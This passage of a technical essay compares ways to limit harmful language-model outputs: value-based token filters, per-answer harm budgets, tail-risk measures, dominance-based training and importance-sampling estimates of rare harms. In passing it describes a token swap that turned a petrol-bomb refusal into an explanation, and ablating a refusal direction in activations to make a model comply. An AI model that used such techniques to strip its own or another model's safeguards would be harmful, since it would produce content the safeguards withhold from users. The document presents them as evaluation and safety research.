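where p₀(x) is the reference model's harm rate on prompt x and the average runs over the prompts that the safe answers come from. The proof follows the odds of harm, (1 − v)/v, while the model writes an answer that will turn out safe. These odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, in which the expected next amount equals the present one. A gambler in such a game has at most a 1 in k chance of ever multiplying the starting amount by k. For the value to fall below c, the odds must rise from p₀/(1 − p₀) to more than (1 − c)/c, and dividing the first by the second gives the bound.

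If every prompt has a 1% harm rate, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most about 1% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.9 disturbs at most about 9%. With a harm rate of 50% and a threshold of 0.5, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

In practice nobody knows v, so the researchers train a small network to estimate it from the language model's internal activations, using 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 answers each and another language model as the judge of safety. The proof may not hold for an estimate, so they calibrate the threshold on held-out safe answers. They record the lowest estimated value along each answer, then pick the highest threshold that keeps the share of these values below it to roughly α or less, where α is a share they choose. The chance of disturbing a new safe answer is then at most α, however bad the estimate, as long as the new prompts and answers resemble the held-out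 ones. A bad estimate lowers the threshold, which reduces protection.

This guarantee covers needless interventions but does not bound the harmful answers that pass the filter, which are common unless α is large. The table gives the share of harmless answers for two sets of prompts, with standard errors of around two percentage points.

| Safe answers that the filter may disturb (α) | HH-RLHF prompts | BeaverTails prompts |
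|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | 86% |
| 5% | 83% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 90% |
| 65% | 96% | 92.5% |
| 85% | 96% | 95% |

The measured rate of needless interventions closely tracked α. So reducing the unsafe share of HH-RLHF answers from 16% to 6.5% meant altering nearly half of the answers that were already safe. An alteration can be as small as one word, and most altered answers presumably stay safe, but the interventions are poorly targeted. Rejecting whole answers with the same judge would leave every answer that the judge classifies as safe unchanged.

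The program draws up to 40 candidates for each token. If the filter rejects all of them, the program uses the one with the highest estimated value. This happened in at most 9.5% of cases, except with α at 85% on the HH-RLHF prompts, where it happened in about 70%. The fallback lets the program continue the text, but with a token that the filter rejected. A developer who wants a limit that holds for every output would need the program to end with a refusal instead.

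Changing a token can also make an output more harmful. In one example, a model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb. The filter replaced a word in the middle of the refusal, and the new continuation described one. Every later token depends on the changed one, so the model can produce content that its original answer avoided.

The natural alternative is token-level tilting, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(λv) and rescales. Einbinder's group compared their filter with a version called controlled decoding. In one matched comparison, the filter gave more harmless answers on all three sets of prompts (93.5% against 90.5%, 93.5% against 79.5%, and 92.5% against 88.5%). Only the second difference is clearly larger than chance, and there the filter was allowed to disturb 85% of safe answers while the tilt ran at the weakest strength they tried. Over the whole range of settings,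 the filter's advantage was that its answers stayed closer in meaning to the reference model's at the same level of safety. Helpfulness was about equal, though the judge counted every refusal of a harmful request as unhelpful, so refusing such a request improved safety but reduced helpfulness by definition.

The difference in similarity makes sense because tilting adjusts the choice of every token in every answer, and in these tests it left no answer unchanged. The filter does nothing until the value falls below the threshold, so a good share of its answers are identical to the reference model's.

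### Keeping a running account of harm

InferenceGuard takes another route to a limit on every output. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each answer its own harm budget d and keep a running account of what is left. The account starts at z₀ = d. When the model adds a token with safety cost c_t, the account becomes

z_{t+1} = ( z_t − c_t ) / γ

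where γ, a discount factor of 0.999, makes costs late in the answer count slightly less. If the account ever reaches zero, the answer receives an infinite penalty. Minimising the average penalty then does the work of a limit on each answer. If an over-budget answer had any positive probability at all, the average would be infinite, so a model with a finite average never produces one.

"Almost surely" here means that the total cost of an answer stays within its budget with probability one. The theorem requires that costs are never negative, since otherwise a safe passage late in an answer could make up for a harmful one earlier, which is safety compensation within a single answer. It also requires that at least one way of generating answers keeps all of them within budget, and that the program finds the optimal way of generating them. Even then, the theorem limits only harm as measured by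 the cost model.

In practice, the program approximates the optimum by searching. It writes in blocks of 32 tokens, evaluates 128 continuations at a time and keeps the best quarter. A large finite number replaces the infinite penalty, and a small trained network predicts whether an unfinished answer will stay within the limit. If every continuation looks unsafe, the program tries again without the tokens that failed. After two rounds it continues with the candidates it has, so it can return an answer that breaks the limit.

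With the intervention, 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's answers stayed within budget, up from 29.47% without it. All of Beaver-7B-v3's answers did, up from 75.89%, though Safe RLHF had already made that model safer. The theorem's "almost surely" guarantee therefore did not fully hold in practice, since about one Alpaca answer in eleven still broke the limit. The intervention also made generation much slower. Each Alpaca answer took 71 seconds instead of 1.1, and each Beaver answer took 39 seconds instead of 1.2.

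The most informative results come from a simpler test in the same paper. Ji and colleagues ran best-of-200 twice on each model, choosing the answer once with a fixed multiplier on cost and once with the running account.

| | Average reward | Average cost | Answers within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, fixed multiplier | 5.25 | −0.72 | 54.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, running account | 7.51 | 0.67 | 60.1% |
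| Beaver-7B-v3, fixed multiplier | 6.61 | −3.62 | 85.8% |
| Beaver-7B-v3, running account | 9.01 | −2.98 | 97.8% |

With the running account the average cost went up, yet more answers stayed within budget and the answers were more helpful. This is stronger evidence of safety compensation than the RePO results, because the sampler and the number of draws are the same in each pair and the method with the higher average cost breaks the limit less often. Ji's group explain that the fixed multiplier keeps pushing already safe answers to become safer, which lowers reward. They set the multiplier by hand at 5 and didn't calibrate it to a budget, so it isn't the best that an average limit can do. The average costs below zero also mean the raw cost model doesn't satisfy the theorem's first condition, unless the account ignores negative costs.

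### Where the position runs into trouble

Truncation helps little on a prompt where the reference model almost never produces an acceptable output. If the safe answers have a total probability of one in a billion, rejection sampling takes a billion draws on average, and the divergence from the reference model is 20.7 nats. In practice the sampler would reach its limit on draws and return a stock refusal. The result would no longer be close to the reference model, but there is little reason to stay close to it on such a prompt.

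Over-refusal is a more serious worry in ordinary use. The easiest way to keep every answer within a limit is to say very little. When Ji and colleagues had a token-by-token search follow the cost model, 98.4% of Beaver's answers stayed within budget, but the average reward fell from 5.83 to 0.01, and the sample answers were barely readable. Khalifa and colleagues note that, in general, a model can obey strict rules perfectly by always repeating one acceptable sentence. Staying close to the reference model rules this out in principle, but it doesn't protect the harmless answers that the score wrongly flags.

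Tilting is hardly better than truncation at preserving harmless outputs that are wrongly flagged. The multiplier that cuts the probability of harmful outputs to a tenth also cuts that of wrongly flagged ones to about a tenth, so a developer who switches to truncation loses only the remaining tenth. Most over-refusal comes from where the developer draws the line between safe and unsafe, and both methods can use the same line.

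Properties that exist only as proportions, such as gender balance, still need an average limit, but this can be combined with a limit on every output. Khalifa's group trained models to write biographies only of people in one field, with half of them about women. The share of biographies in the right field rose to between 74.7% for science and 92.9% for sports, and the share about women rose from 7.4% to between 28.8% and 37.7%. A checker could discard each biography that was still in the wrong field. To make half the biographies about women in the sports model, where the share was 31.9%, a sampler would have to discard about 53% of the men's biographies at random, which is an exponential tilt.

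Training also poses a difficulty. Methods such as Safe RLHF look for a multiplier that balances helpfulness against harm. They rely on strong duality, which means that penalizing harm with the best multiplier gives the same result as imposing the limit directly. The usual condition for strong duality, Slater's condition, requires that some model meet the limit with room to spare. No model can do this when the harm score can't go below zero and the budget is zero. Peng and colleagues conclude that strong duality is very likely to fail.

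That is too pessimistic for exact distributions over a finite set of outputs, where there is no duality gap. As λ grows, the dual function's lower bound on the divergence rises to −ln(1 − p₀), which is exactly the divergence that truncation produces. But no finite λ meets a budget of zero, as with any budget equal to the lowest score. At a harm rate of 1%, a budget of 0.1% needs λ ≈ 2.3, 0.01% needs 4.6, and 0.001% needs 6.9. A neural network can't represent every distribution, so real training can also have a true gap.

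Training methods therefore soften the limit. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which fine-tunes language models with a separate constraint for each example, adapts an old technique from supervised learning. Each constraint gets a slack variable, the amount by which the model may break it, and training penalises the slack. The smallest slack that allows a cost c under a limit of zero is max(c, 0), so a penalty proportional to the slack is the same as RePO's. With any finite penalty, some violations can remain worthwhile. RePO also divides the training signal from unsafe answers by 1 + λ to keep it on the same scale as the signal from safe ones, so an unsafe answer never weighs much more than a safe one, however large λ becomes. This may be one reason 4% of Alpaca's answers stayed unsafe. Rejecting flagged answers after training needs no multiplier, so it avoids this problem.

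### Harms that call for a limit on every output

The case for a limit on every output is strongest when a single output can do severe damage. A service that gives a million answers a day under a harm budget of 0.1% may give a thousand harmful ones. A thousand rude remarks could be acceptable in exchange for leaving the model otherwise unchanged, but no gain in fluency or style across the other 999,000 answers makes up for a thousand working instructions for a nerve agent. That gain is also tiny, as the calculation above shows.

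The case for limiting every output is also stronger when the harm can't be undone. If a model gives a user the wrong refund policy, the user can complain and the company can correct it. But once someone has copied a recipe for a weapon or a stranger's home address, improving the model doesn't help. An average over many answers suits harms that a company can repair or compensate, because good answers and repairs can then offset the bad answers.

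A strict limit is desirable when a harm is severe and irreversible, but enforcing one also requires that the harm be recognisable from a single output. A checker that sees one answer at a time can detect a complete recipe, but not one that someone pieces together from the answers to twenty innocent-looking questions.

A defender of average limits can reply that severity belongs in the score. In the drain example, suppose the toxic mixture scores 100 instead of 1, and the budget is still 0.03. The tilt then needs λ ≈ 0.66, which leaves the mixture with a probability of about 4 in 10³¹. The average limit has effectively banned the mixture, and it still limits how often the model fails to mention gloves. The probabilities are 0.94 for the sound advice and 0.06 for the caustic cleaner, and the divergence is 0.0236 nats. Banning the mixture outright and keeping the average at 0.03 gives the same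 figures. So for the gravest harms the two approaches produce almost the same model, provided someone is willing to score those harms high enough. The advantage of the per-output limit is that nobody has to decide how many answers that fail to mention gloves are as bad as one that produces toxic gas.

A limit on every output works less well for harms in the middle of the scale. In the first comparison of the limits, a threshold of 0.5 removes the toxic mixture but not the caustic cleaner, which could appear in every answer. Lowering the threshold would ban the cleaner, even though that advice is mostly sound and lacks only a warning. Many harms have no natural point at which a bad answer becomes unacceptable.

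## The case for limiting the worst share of outputs

A tail limit caps the average score of the worst few per cent of outputs. It is stricter about severe harm than a harm budget, and it doesn't require choosing the point at which a bad answer becomes unacceptable. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* argues for a tail limit because averages allow safety compensation. RePO avoids that problem by cutting the score off at zero, but a second objection to averages still applies.

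Suppose an insult scores 1, working weapon instructions score 100 and everything else scores 0. Model M insults the user in 2.99% of its answers and never gives weapon instructions. Model S insults the user in 1.99% of its answers and gives weapon instructions in one answer out of 10,000. Both have an average harm of 0.0299, so they either both meet a given harm budget or both exceed it. At a million answers a day, model S gives weapon instructions about 100 times a day.

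### Measuring the tail

| | Model M | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of scores 0, 1, 100 | 0.9701, 0.0299, 0 | 0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001 |
| Average | 0.0299 | 0.0299 |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 1 | 1.99 |
| Average of the worst 0.01% | 1 | 100 |
| Spectral risk, weight 2u | 0.0589 | 0.0594 |

The 99% quantile, which banks call value at risk, is the lowest score that at least 99% of outputs do not exceed. It is 1 for both models, and it would still be 1 if weapon instructions scored a million. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, objects that a quantile shows where the worst losses begin but not how large they are.

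The quantile of a total can also exceed the sum of the quantiles of its parts. If each of two independent answers has a 0.6% chance of an insult, the 99% quantile of each answer's score is 0. A conversation containing both has a 1.2% chance of at least one insult, so the 99% quantile of its total score is 1. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give this fault as one reason to prefer conditional value at risk, the average of the worst share. For the worst 1%, that average is 0.6 for each answer and about 1.0 for the conversation, which is less than the two answers' sum of 1.2.

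The worst 1% of model S's answers consists of all the weapon instructions (0.01% of answers) and about half of the insults (0.99%). Its average is

(0.0001 × 100 + 0.0099 × 1) / 0.01 = 1.99

The insults all have the same score and only some fit into the worst 1%, so the calculation has to split them. Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper avoids this problem by assuming that scores vary continuously. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the definition to discrete scores.

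The average harm in the worst 10% of answers doesn't distinguish the two models. Fewer than 10% of either model's answers score above zero, so the worst 10% contains all the harm, and its average is the ordinary average divided by 0.1. When scores can't go below zero, a tail limit therefore adds nothing to a harm budget unless the share α is smaller than the harm rate. To single out a catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 answers, a developer needs an α not much larger than 0.0001.

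Spectral risk measures, which Acerbi introduced, replace the single cut-off with a weight for every quantile:

ρ(c) = ∫ φ(u) Q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The weights φ(u) are never negative, never fall as u rises, and average 1. Acerbi's rule is that a sound measure "assigns bigger weights to worse cases". Equal weights give the ordinary average, and a weight of 1/α on the worst share α gives conditional value at risk. In the last row of the table, which uses φ(u) = 2u, the two models have almost equal values. All their harm lies in the top 3% of outputs, where this weight is nearly constant, so a gently rising weight can't do much about rare harms either.

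### Comparing whole distributions

First-order stochastic dominance compares models without requiring a choice of weights. One model is safer than another in this sense if, for every threshold, its harm score is no more likely to exceed that threshold. Equivalently, none of its quantiles is higher. In the drain example, deleting the toxic mixture lowers the chance of a score of 0.5 or more from 10% to 8.2% and the chance of a score of 1 from 2% to zero, so the new model dominates the reference. Every spectral risk measure, including the average, is therefore no higher than before.

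Many pairs of models can't be ordered this way. Model M, for example, is more likely than model S to score at least 1 (2.99% against 2%) but less likely to score 100. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) argues that first-order comparisons don't assess the tail, and ranks models by second-order dominance instead. For a harm score, one model dominates another if its average harm over the worst share of outputs is no higher, whatever the size of that share. Model M passes this test against model S, which matches the intuition that M is safer.

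### Training for dominance: RAD

Chittepu and colleagues turned first-order dominance into a training method in March 2026, under the name Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It maximises helpfulness, less the usual KL penalty, subject to

∫ w(u) max( Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u), 0 ) du ≥ m

Here Q_ref and Q_new are the quantiles of harm for the reference model and the trained one, w(u) is the weight on quantile u, and m is the required improvement. Both quantiles are taken over prompts and outputs together. Choosing w to put more weight on the high quantiles targets a particular spectral risk measure.

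Training starts by sampling two answers per prompt from the current model and scoring them with a learned cost model. The program pools the scores across processors and computes their quantiles. It compares these with the reference model's quantiles by solving an optimal transport problem, which finds how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. A small smoothing term gives the solution a usable derivative, which measures how much lowering each quantile would help. Each answer then receives its helpfulness reward plus a bonus for every quantile that it scores at or below, with larger bonuses where lowering the quantile helps more. A multiplier λ scales the bonuses, and the program adjusts it between model updates.

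The constraint counts only improvements, not deteriorations. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "does not by itself certify" dominance, as the two models above illustrate. With equal weights, moving from model S to model M counts as an improvement of 0.0099 because weapon instructions disappear. But moving from M to S also counts as an improvement of 0.0099, because insults become rarer, even though the model now gives out weapon instructions. If no quantile gets worse, the constraint guarantees that the weighted risk falls by at least m. Chittepu and colleagues report that the deteriorations typically approach zero towards the end of training, but a developer would have to check this for each model.

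For the experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to follow instructions and used the result as the reference model. They then trained it with RAD under seven weightings and with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. The required improvement was 10 points of cost, and they set Safe RLHF's budget to match. The table gives the share of answers the cost model judged safe on BeaverTails prompts. It also gives the results of comparisons with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, where GPT-4o-mini judged which of the two answers was less harmful.

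| | Safe, BeaverTails | HarmBench: less harmful | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, near the 90% quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights (from insurance) | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
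| RAD, quadratic weights | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

The results are stronger evidence for weighting the tail than for dominance itself. RAD with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF on either test, while the quadratic and exponential versions did better on both and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. Several of the other differences are within the variation between the three training runs. The version that targeted the area around the 90% quantile was less safe on BeaverTails and very unstable, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

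The worst-10% version gives the clearest sign that a method can do better on the worst outputs while doing worse on average. Compared with the starting model, it reduced average cost by about 9% less than Safe RLHF did, but reduced the average of the worst tenth by about two-thirds more. It lost some helpfulness in exchange. None of these experiments tests very rare harms, though. An event that happens once in 10,000 answers makes up only a thousandth of the worst tenth.

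### Whether an average limit ignores the tail

The objection to averages is correct about the limit itself. If model S is the reference and the budget is half its average harm, or 0.01495, a model that never insulted anyone but gave weapon instructions in 0.0149% of its answers would be within budget. It would also give those instructions about 50% more often than model S does.

But the tilt is only one of the distributions within budget, and it nearly eliminates severe harm. It meets this budget with a multiplier of λ ≈ 0.291, which scales the weight of each insult by exp(−0.291), or about 0.75, and the weight of weapon instructions by exp(−29.1), or about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Insults fall from 1.99% to 1.495% of answers, and weapon instructions from one in 10,000 to about one in 4 × 10¹⁶. The divergence is 0.0008 nats. Halving both kinds of harm would also meet the budget, but the divergence would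 be about four times as large, at 0.0031 nats, and one in 20,000 answers would still contain weapon instructions.

The tilt removes a larger share of severe outputs than of insults because each severe output uses a hundred times as much of the budget, and removing it changes the model no more than removing an insult does. The tilt had a similar effect in the drain example when the toxic mixture scored 100.

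More generally, the exact tilt dominates the reference model whatever the scores. The factor exp(−λc)/Z falls as c rises, so it is above 1 for low scores and below 1 for high ones. This moves probability from high scores to low ones, so the chance of exceeding any threshold cannot rise. Every quantile and every spectral risk measure is therefore at least as low as before. Tilting towards higher scores has the opposite effect. In *Scenario Weights for Importance Measurement (SWIM)*, Pesenti, Bettini and colleagues (2021) reweighted 100,000 simulated losses from a risk model to raise the mean from 100 to 110 with the least KL divergence, and the whole distribution of losses shifted upwards.

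This is a good answer to the objection against the average limit, with two qualifications. First, when training also rewards helpfulness, the tilt dominates the helpfulness-trained model, but that model may have a worse tail than the original. Second, a network trained under an average limit isn't guaranteed to match the tilt, so it may leave more of the tail than the formula would.

The protection also depends on how the scorer grades severity. For example, the developer could keep the budget at 0.01495 while the scorer gives weapon instructions a score below 100.

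| Score given to weapon instructions | λ | Weapon instructions after the tilt | True average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.291 | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0150 |
| 10 | 0.295 | 1 in 190,000 | 0.0154 |
| 1 | 0.296 | 1 in 13,400 | 0.0224 |

If the scorer rates weapon instructions no higher than an insult, the tilt cuts both by about a quarter. The measured average harm is then within budget, but the true average is 0.022, which is 1.5 times the budget. A score of 10 is also far too low, but it is enough to remove about 95% of the weapon instructions. So the scorer doesn't have to be precise, but it must score the worst harms much higher than ordinary ones. Many scorers don't, including the judge that Angell and colleagues used, whose top grade is only four times its lowest grade for harm.

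A tail limit on the same score wouldn't help. If insults and weapon instructions both score 1, the worst 1% of answers averages 1 whichever of the two it contains.

### Writing tail limits as average limits

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) says that measures based on an expected loss don't suit low-probability harms. It develops a way to control the tail directly by calibrating a model's outputs against human harm scores, without retraining the model. However, a developer can also express a tail limit as an expected value by averaging a different score.

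The simplest case is a limit on the probability of exceeding a threshold t. Give an output the score 1 if c(y) > t and 0 otherwise. The average of this new score is the probability of exceeding t, so

P( c(y) > t ) ≤ δ

is an ordinary harm-rate budget, and the tilt solves it. Kroell, Pesenti and Jaimungal (2022), in *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models*, use the same device for insurance losses. They look for the nearest model in which losses are worse, so their tilt runs in the opposite direction, but the formula is the same. As with any yes/no score, the tilt reduces everything above t by the same factor, whether it is just over the threshold or a hundred times higher.

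For the average of the worst share, Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that

CVaR_α(c) = the minimum over t of t + (1/α) E[ max(c(y) − t, 0) ]

The expected value here is the average excess over t. For the worst 1% of model S's answers, t = 0 gives 2.99, t = 1 gives 1.99 and t = 2 gives 2.98. The minimum is at t = 1, and it equals the 1.99 found directly. Because the formula takes a minimum, any single t gives an upper bound. A developer who wants the average of the worst share to be at most κ can therefore fix a t below κ and require

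E[ max(c(y) − t, 0) ] ≤ α(κ − t)

This is an average limit on the excess, and the nearest distribution that meets it is

q(y) = p(y) exp( −λ max(c(y) − t, 0) ) / Z

The tilt leaves outputs that score t or less in their original proportions and reduces the weight of the rest exponentially, with the worst reduced most. Rejection sampling works as before and never rejects an output that scores t or less.

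Suppose the developer of model S wants to reduce the average harm of the worst 1% of outputs from 1.99 to 1.1. With t = 1, the excess budget is 0.001 and λ is about 0.023. The sampler keeps about one in ten of the weapon instructions and all of the insults, and the divergence is 0.00007 nats. With t = 0, the requirement becomes an ordinary harm budget of 0.011. The sampler then removes nearly half of the insults, and the divergence is 0.0025 nats, almost forty times as large. The tail limit holds for any threshold, but a badly chosen one can change the model far more than necessary.

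The developer therefore has to try several thresholds and keep the one that gives the smallest divergence. For a fixed threshold t, the nearest distribution is unique, as with any average limit. When t can vary, two quite different models can tie for nearest, because a mixture of two models can have a worse tail than either of them, so the set of distributions that meet a tail limit isn't convex. In practice, searching over t adds little work, since t is a single number and the developer can use the same sample of outputs for every value, provided the sample contains enough severe outputs to measure the excess.

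Kroell and colleagues fix the threshold t by adding a second constraint, which makes t the quantile at which the worst share begins. Pesenti and colleagues show the effect on a simulated loan portfolio. When they raised only the 90% quantile of losses, by 20%, every loss in the tail got the same extra weight, and the worst 10% of losses averaged 2,535. When they also required that average to be 3,500, the weights rose exponentially with the size of the loss.

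The threshold can also be learned during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* applies Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula to low rewards instead of high harm, separately for each prompt. A second network, trained together with the language model, predicts t from the prompt and the share α. The language model also takes α as an input, so the user can choose it after training, with a small α for medical advice and a larger one for creative writing. On models of up to eight billion parameters, this performed about as well as training a separate model for each α. Building α into the model's weights controlled the behaviour more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

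The same rewriting works for spectral risk measures, which Acerbi showed are weighted mixtures of worst-share averages. With one threshold for each component, the mixture becomes the average of a single new score, the sum of excesses over the thresholds. This score rises more steeply as outputs get worse, so a developer who limits the average of a steeply graded score is already limiting the tail. A developer who prefers a spectral limit still has to decide how steep the grading should be.

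## Whether rare harms can be measured well enough

A harm budget is only as reliable as the estimate of harm it uses, which comes from a finite number of outputs. A few thousand outputs are enough to measure insults that appear in one answer out of a hundred, but weapon instructions that appear in one answer out of a million are much harder to measure because a sample of that size will probably contain none.

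### How many outputs a budget takes

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 outputs from a model with a 1% harm rate. On average, about ten will be harmful, with a standard deviation of about three, so the estimated rate has a relative error of about 32%. For any small rate, the relative error is about one over the square root of the expected number of harmful outputs, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 harmful outputs.

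Showing that harm is rare takes fewer sampled outputs than measuring it. If the harm rate is r, the chance that N outputs are all harmless is (1 − r)^N, or roughly exp(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A developer who finds no harm in N outputs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N.

| Harm rate | Harmless outputs needed to show the rate is lower | Outputs needed to measure it within 10% | Harmful outputs per billion |
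|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million | 1,000 |

A service that gives a billion answers a day at the last rate still gives a thousand harmful ones every day.

Even a model well within the limit can fail such a test. If the limit is one in a million and the true rate is ten times lower, three million outputs still contain at least one harmful output 26% of the time. After one harmful output, the bound rises to 4.7/N, so the developer needs 4.7 million outputs in total, with no second harmful one. The judge also makes mistakes, and if it wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, people have to read about 300 false alarms. Testing a separate limit for each of the 313 requests that Angell and colleagues used would take almost a billion outputs.

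Random sampling therefore works for common, mild harms but fails for rare, grave ones. People accept only lower rates of worse harms, and checking for a lower rate takes more outputs. Estimates of an average harm score have the same problem. Model S from the earlier comparison has an average harm of 0.0299, a third of which comes from the one answer in 10,000 that gives weapon instructions (score 100). A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing no weapon instructions, in which case the estimated average is about 0.02, a third too low. If the sample contains one such answer, the estimate is about 0.12, four times the true value.

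### Training on events that rarely occur

A model can't easily learn to avoid outputs that rarely appear during training. Smith and colleagues tested this with a small diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples. Its outputs were numbers clustered around two values, and training had to halve the probability of one cluster. Using batches of 100 samples, they varied that cluster's starting probability from 0.8 to about 0.0001. At 0.01, both of their training losses removed 80–90% of the error. At 0.001, both removed about half, and at lower probabilities they did worse.

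It is surprising that training worked at all at a probability of 0.001, since about nine in ten batches contain no example of the rare event. A poor estimate of the multiplier probably wasn't the main problem, because the reward loss used an estimate from 100,000 samples, which contain about 100 rare events at that probability. Smith and colleagues suspect that larger batches would help, which seems likely, because a batch of 1,000 at 0.001 contains about as many rare events as a batch of 100 at 0.01. But halving a rate is a modest goal compared with the tenfold cuts in the earlier examples.

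A second test raised the rare cluster's probability to 0.8, and this worked well even when the probability started at 0.001. Raising a probability is easier than reducing harm because each success makes the event more common in the next batch, whereas each success at reducing harm leaves fewer examples for training to learn from.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe, which trains a second model to produce bad outputs. The second model's target is

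p(y) exp(−a r(y)) / Z

where p is the main model at its current stage of training, r is the reward and a > 0 sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. This is an exponential tilt towards harm.

At each step, the program draws one set of outputs from the main model and uses it for ordinary reinforcement learning. It draws another set from the second model, weights these outputs to match the target, and lowers the main model's probability of producing them. It also updates the second model, whose target changes as the main model improves. The second model's training penalises it for missing any kind of bad output in the target, because the main model can't learn to avoid outputs that the second model never produces.

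In a toy test by Zhao and colleagues, the small language model DistilGPT2 added two tokens to "This man is a", and 19 tokens, mostly swear words, counted as bad. The outputs were short enough to calculate the exact probability of a bad one. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling to a much lower level, at almost the same average reward.

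They then trained a 135-million-parameter model to write up to 20 tokens and a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write up to 100, on 20,000 prompts that included adversarial ones. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below a strict cut-off. RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per update, so they gave the other methods twice as many updates. RePULSe still gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs, although for the smaller model it did so only at the lowest rates of bad outputs. It also appeared to make the models harder to attack, but that test used only ten prompts.

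The evaluation also depended on rare events. For the smaller model, bad outputs were very roughly the worst 0.01%, so the 50,000 test outputs from each training run would contain about five bad ones. Ten runs per setting would give about 50 bad outputs, enough to detect a large difference between methods but not a small one.

In RePULSe, the developer sets the weight of the extra loss by hand, so the training isn't designed to meet a particular budget. Zhao and colleagues also warn that if the main model starts out safe, the second model may have little to learn from. Commercial chatbots usually do start out safe. A capable second model would also be dangerous if someone stole it.

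### Estimating harm from a less safe model

The same idea can make rare harm measurable. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied small models and output probabilities too low to estimate by random sampling. One of its methods, which searched for inputs that cause the rare output, tended to do better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations. Angell's group instead keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model.

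They draw k outputs from a deliberately less safe model s and estimate the original model's harm rate as

r̂ = (1/k) Σ c(yᵢ) p(yᵢ) / s(yᵢ)

where c is a yes/no harm score and p(y)/s(y) is the importance weight. If s can produce every harmful output that p can, the estimate is right on average.

Suppose the original model's harm rate is one in 10,000, and the less safe model is harmful half the time, with the same relative probabilities among its harmful outputs. Of 500 draws from the less safe model, about 250 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002, and the estimated harm rate has a relative error of about 4.5%. Sampling from the original model would take five million draws to be as accurate.

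An ideal unsafe model would produce only the original model's harmful outputs, in their original proportions. Real unsafe models don't match those proportions exactly. To build one, Angell and colleagues recorded a model's internal activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction linked to refusing. Partly removing this direction while the model writes makes it comply more often. Two more settings keep the result close to the original. One mixes the two models' next-token probabilities, and the other switches to the original model after a given number of tokens. The group used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that came closest to the ideal.

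With 1,000 draws per request, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 random draws. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling, and that it can measure a harm rate near one in 10,000 with 500 draws. The comparison is weakest at that rate because 10,000 random draws contain one harmful output on average and none 37% of the time, and the group excluded requests where the random draws found none. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, the estimate from 10,000 random draws has a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The reduction in samples could therefore be larger than 20-fold, but this comparison couldn't have detected it.

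A separate check shows more convincingly that the estimates identify dangerous prompts. For each of 100 requests, the group took the rewording with the highest estimated harm rate and drew 100 random answers to it from Llama-3.1-8B. At least one answer was harmful for 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests.

The smallest estimates have no comparable support. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated harm rate was five in a trillion for the model Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's true rate can't be zero, and one rewording of the request raised the estimate to 14%.

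The method also requires access to the model's weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, 2026) instead uses a Markov chain to sample from a tilted model, but its experiments measured readability rather than harm, in a model trained on simple stories.

### When importance weights mislead

The most dangerous failure is an estimate that is too low but looks precise. Suppose the original model produces two kinds of harm, insults and weapon instructions, each in one answer out of 10,000. The less safe model insults users half the time but gives weapon instructions only once in a million answers. In 500 draws from the less safe model, weapon instructions almost never appear, so the estimate is usually about one in 10,000, half the true rate. It looks precise because the insults all have similar weights. About once in 2,000 such experiments, one set of weapon instructions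 does appear, with a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to 20%. These rare overestimates make the average over many experiments correct.

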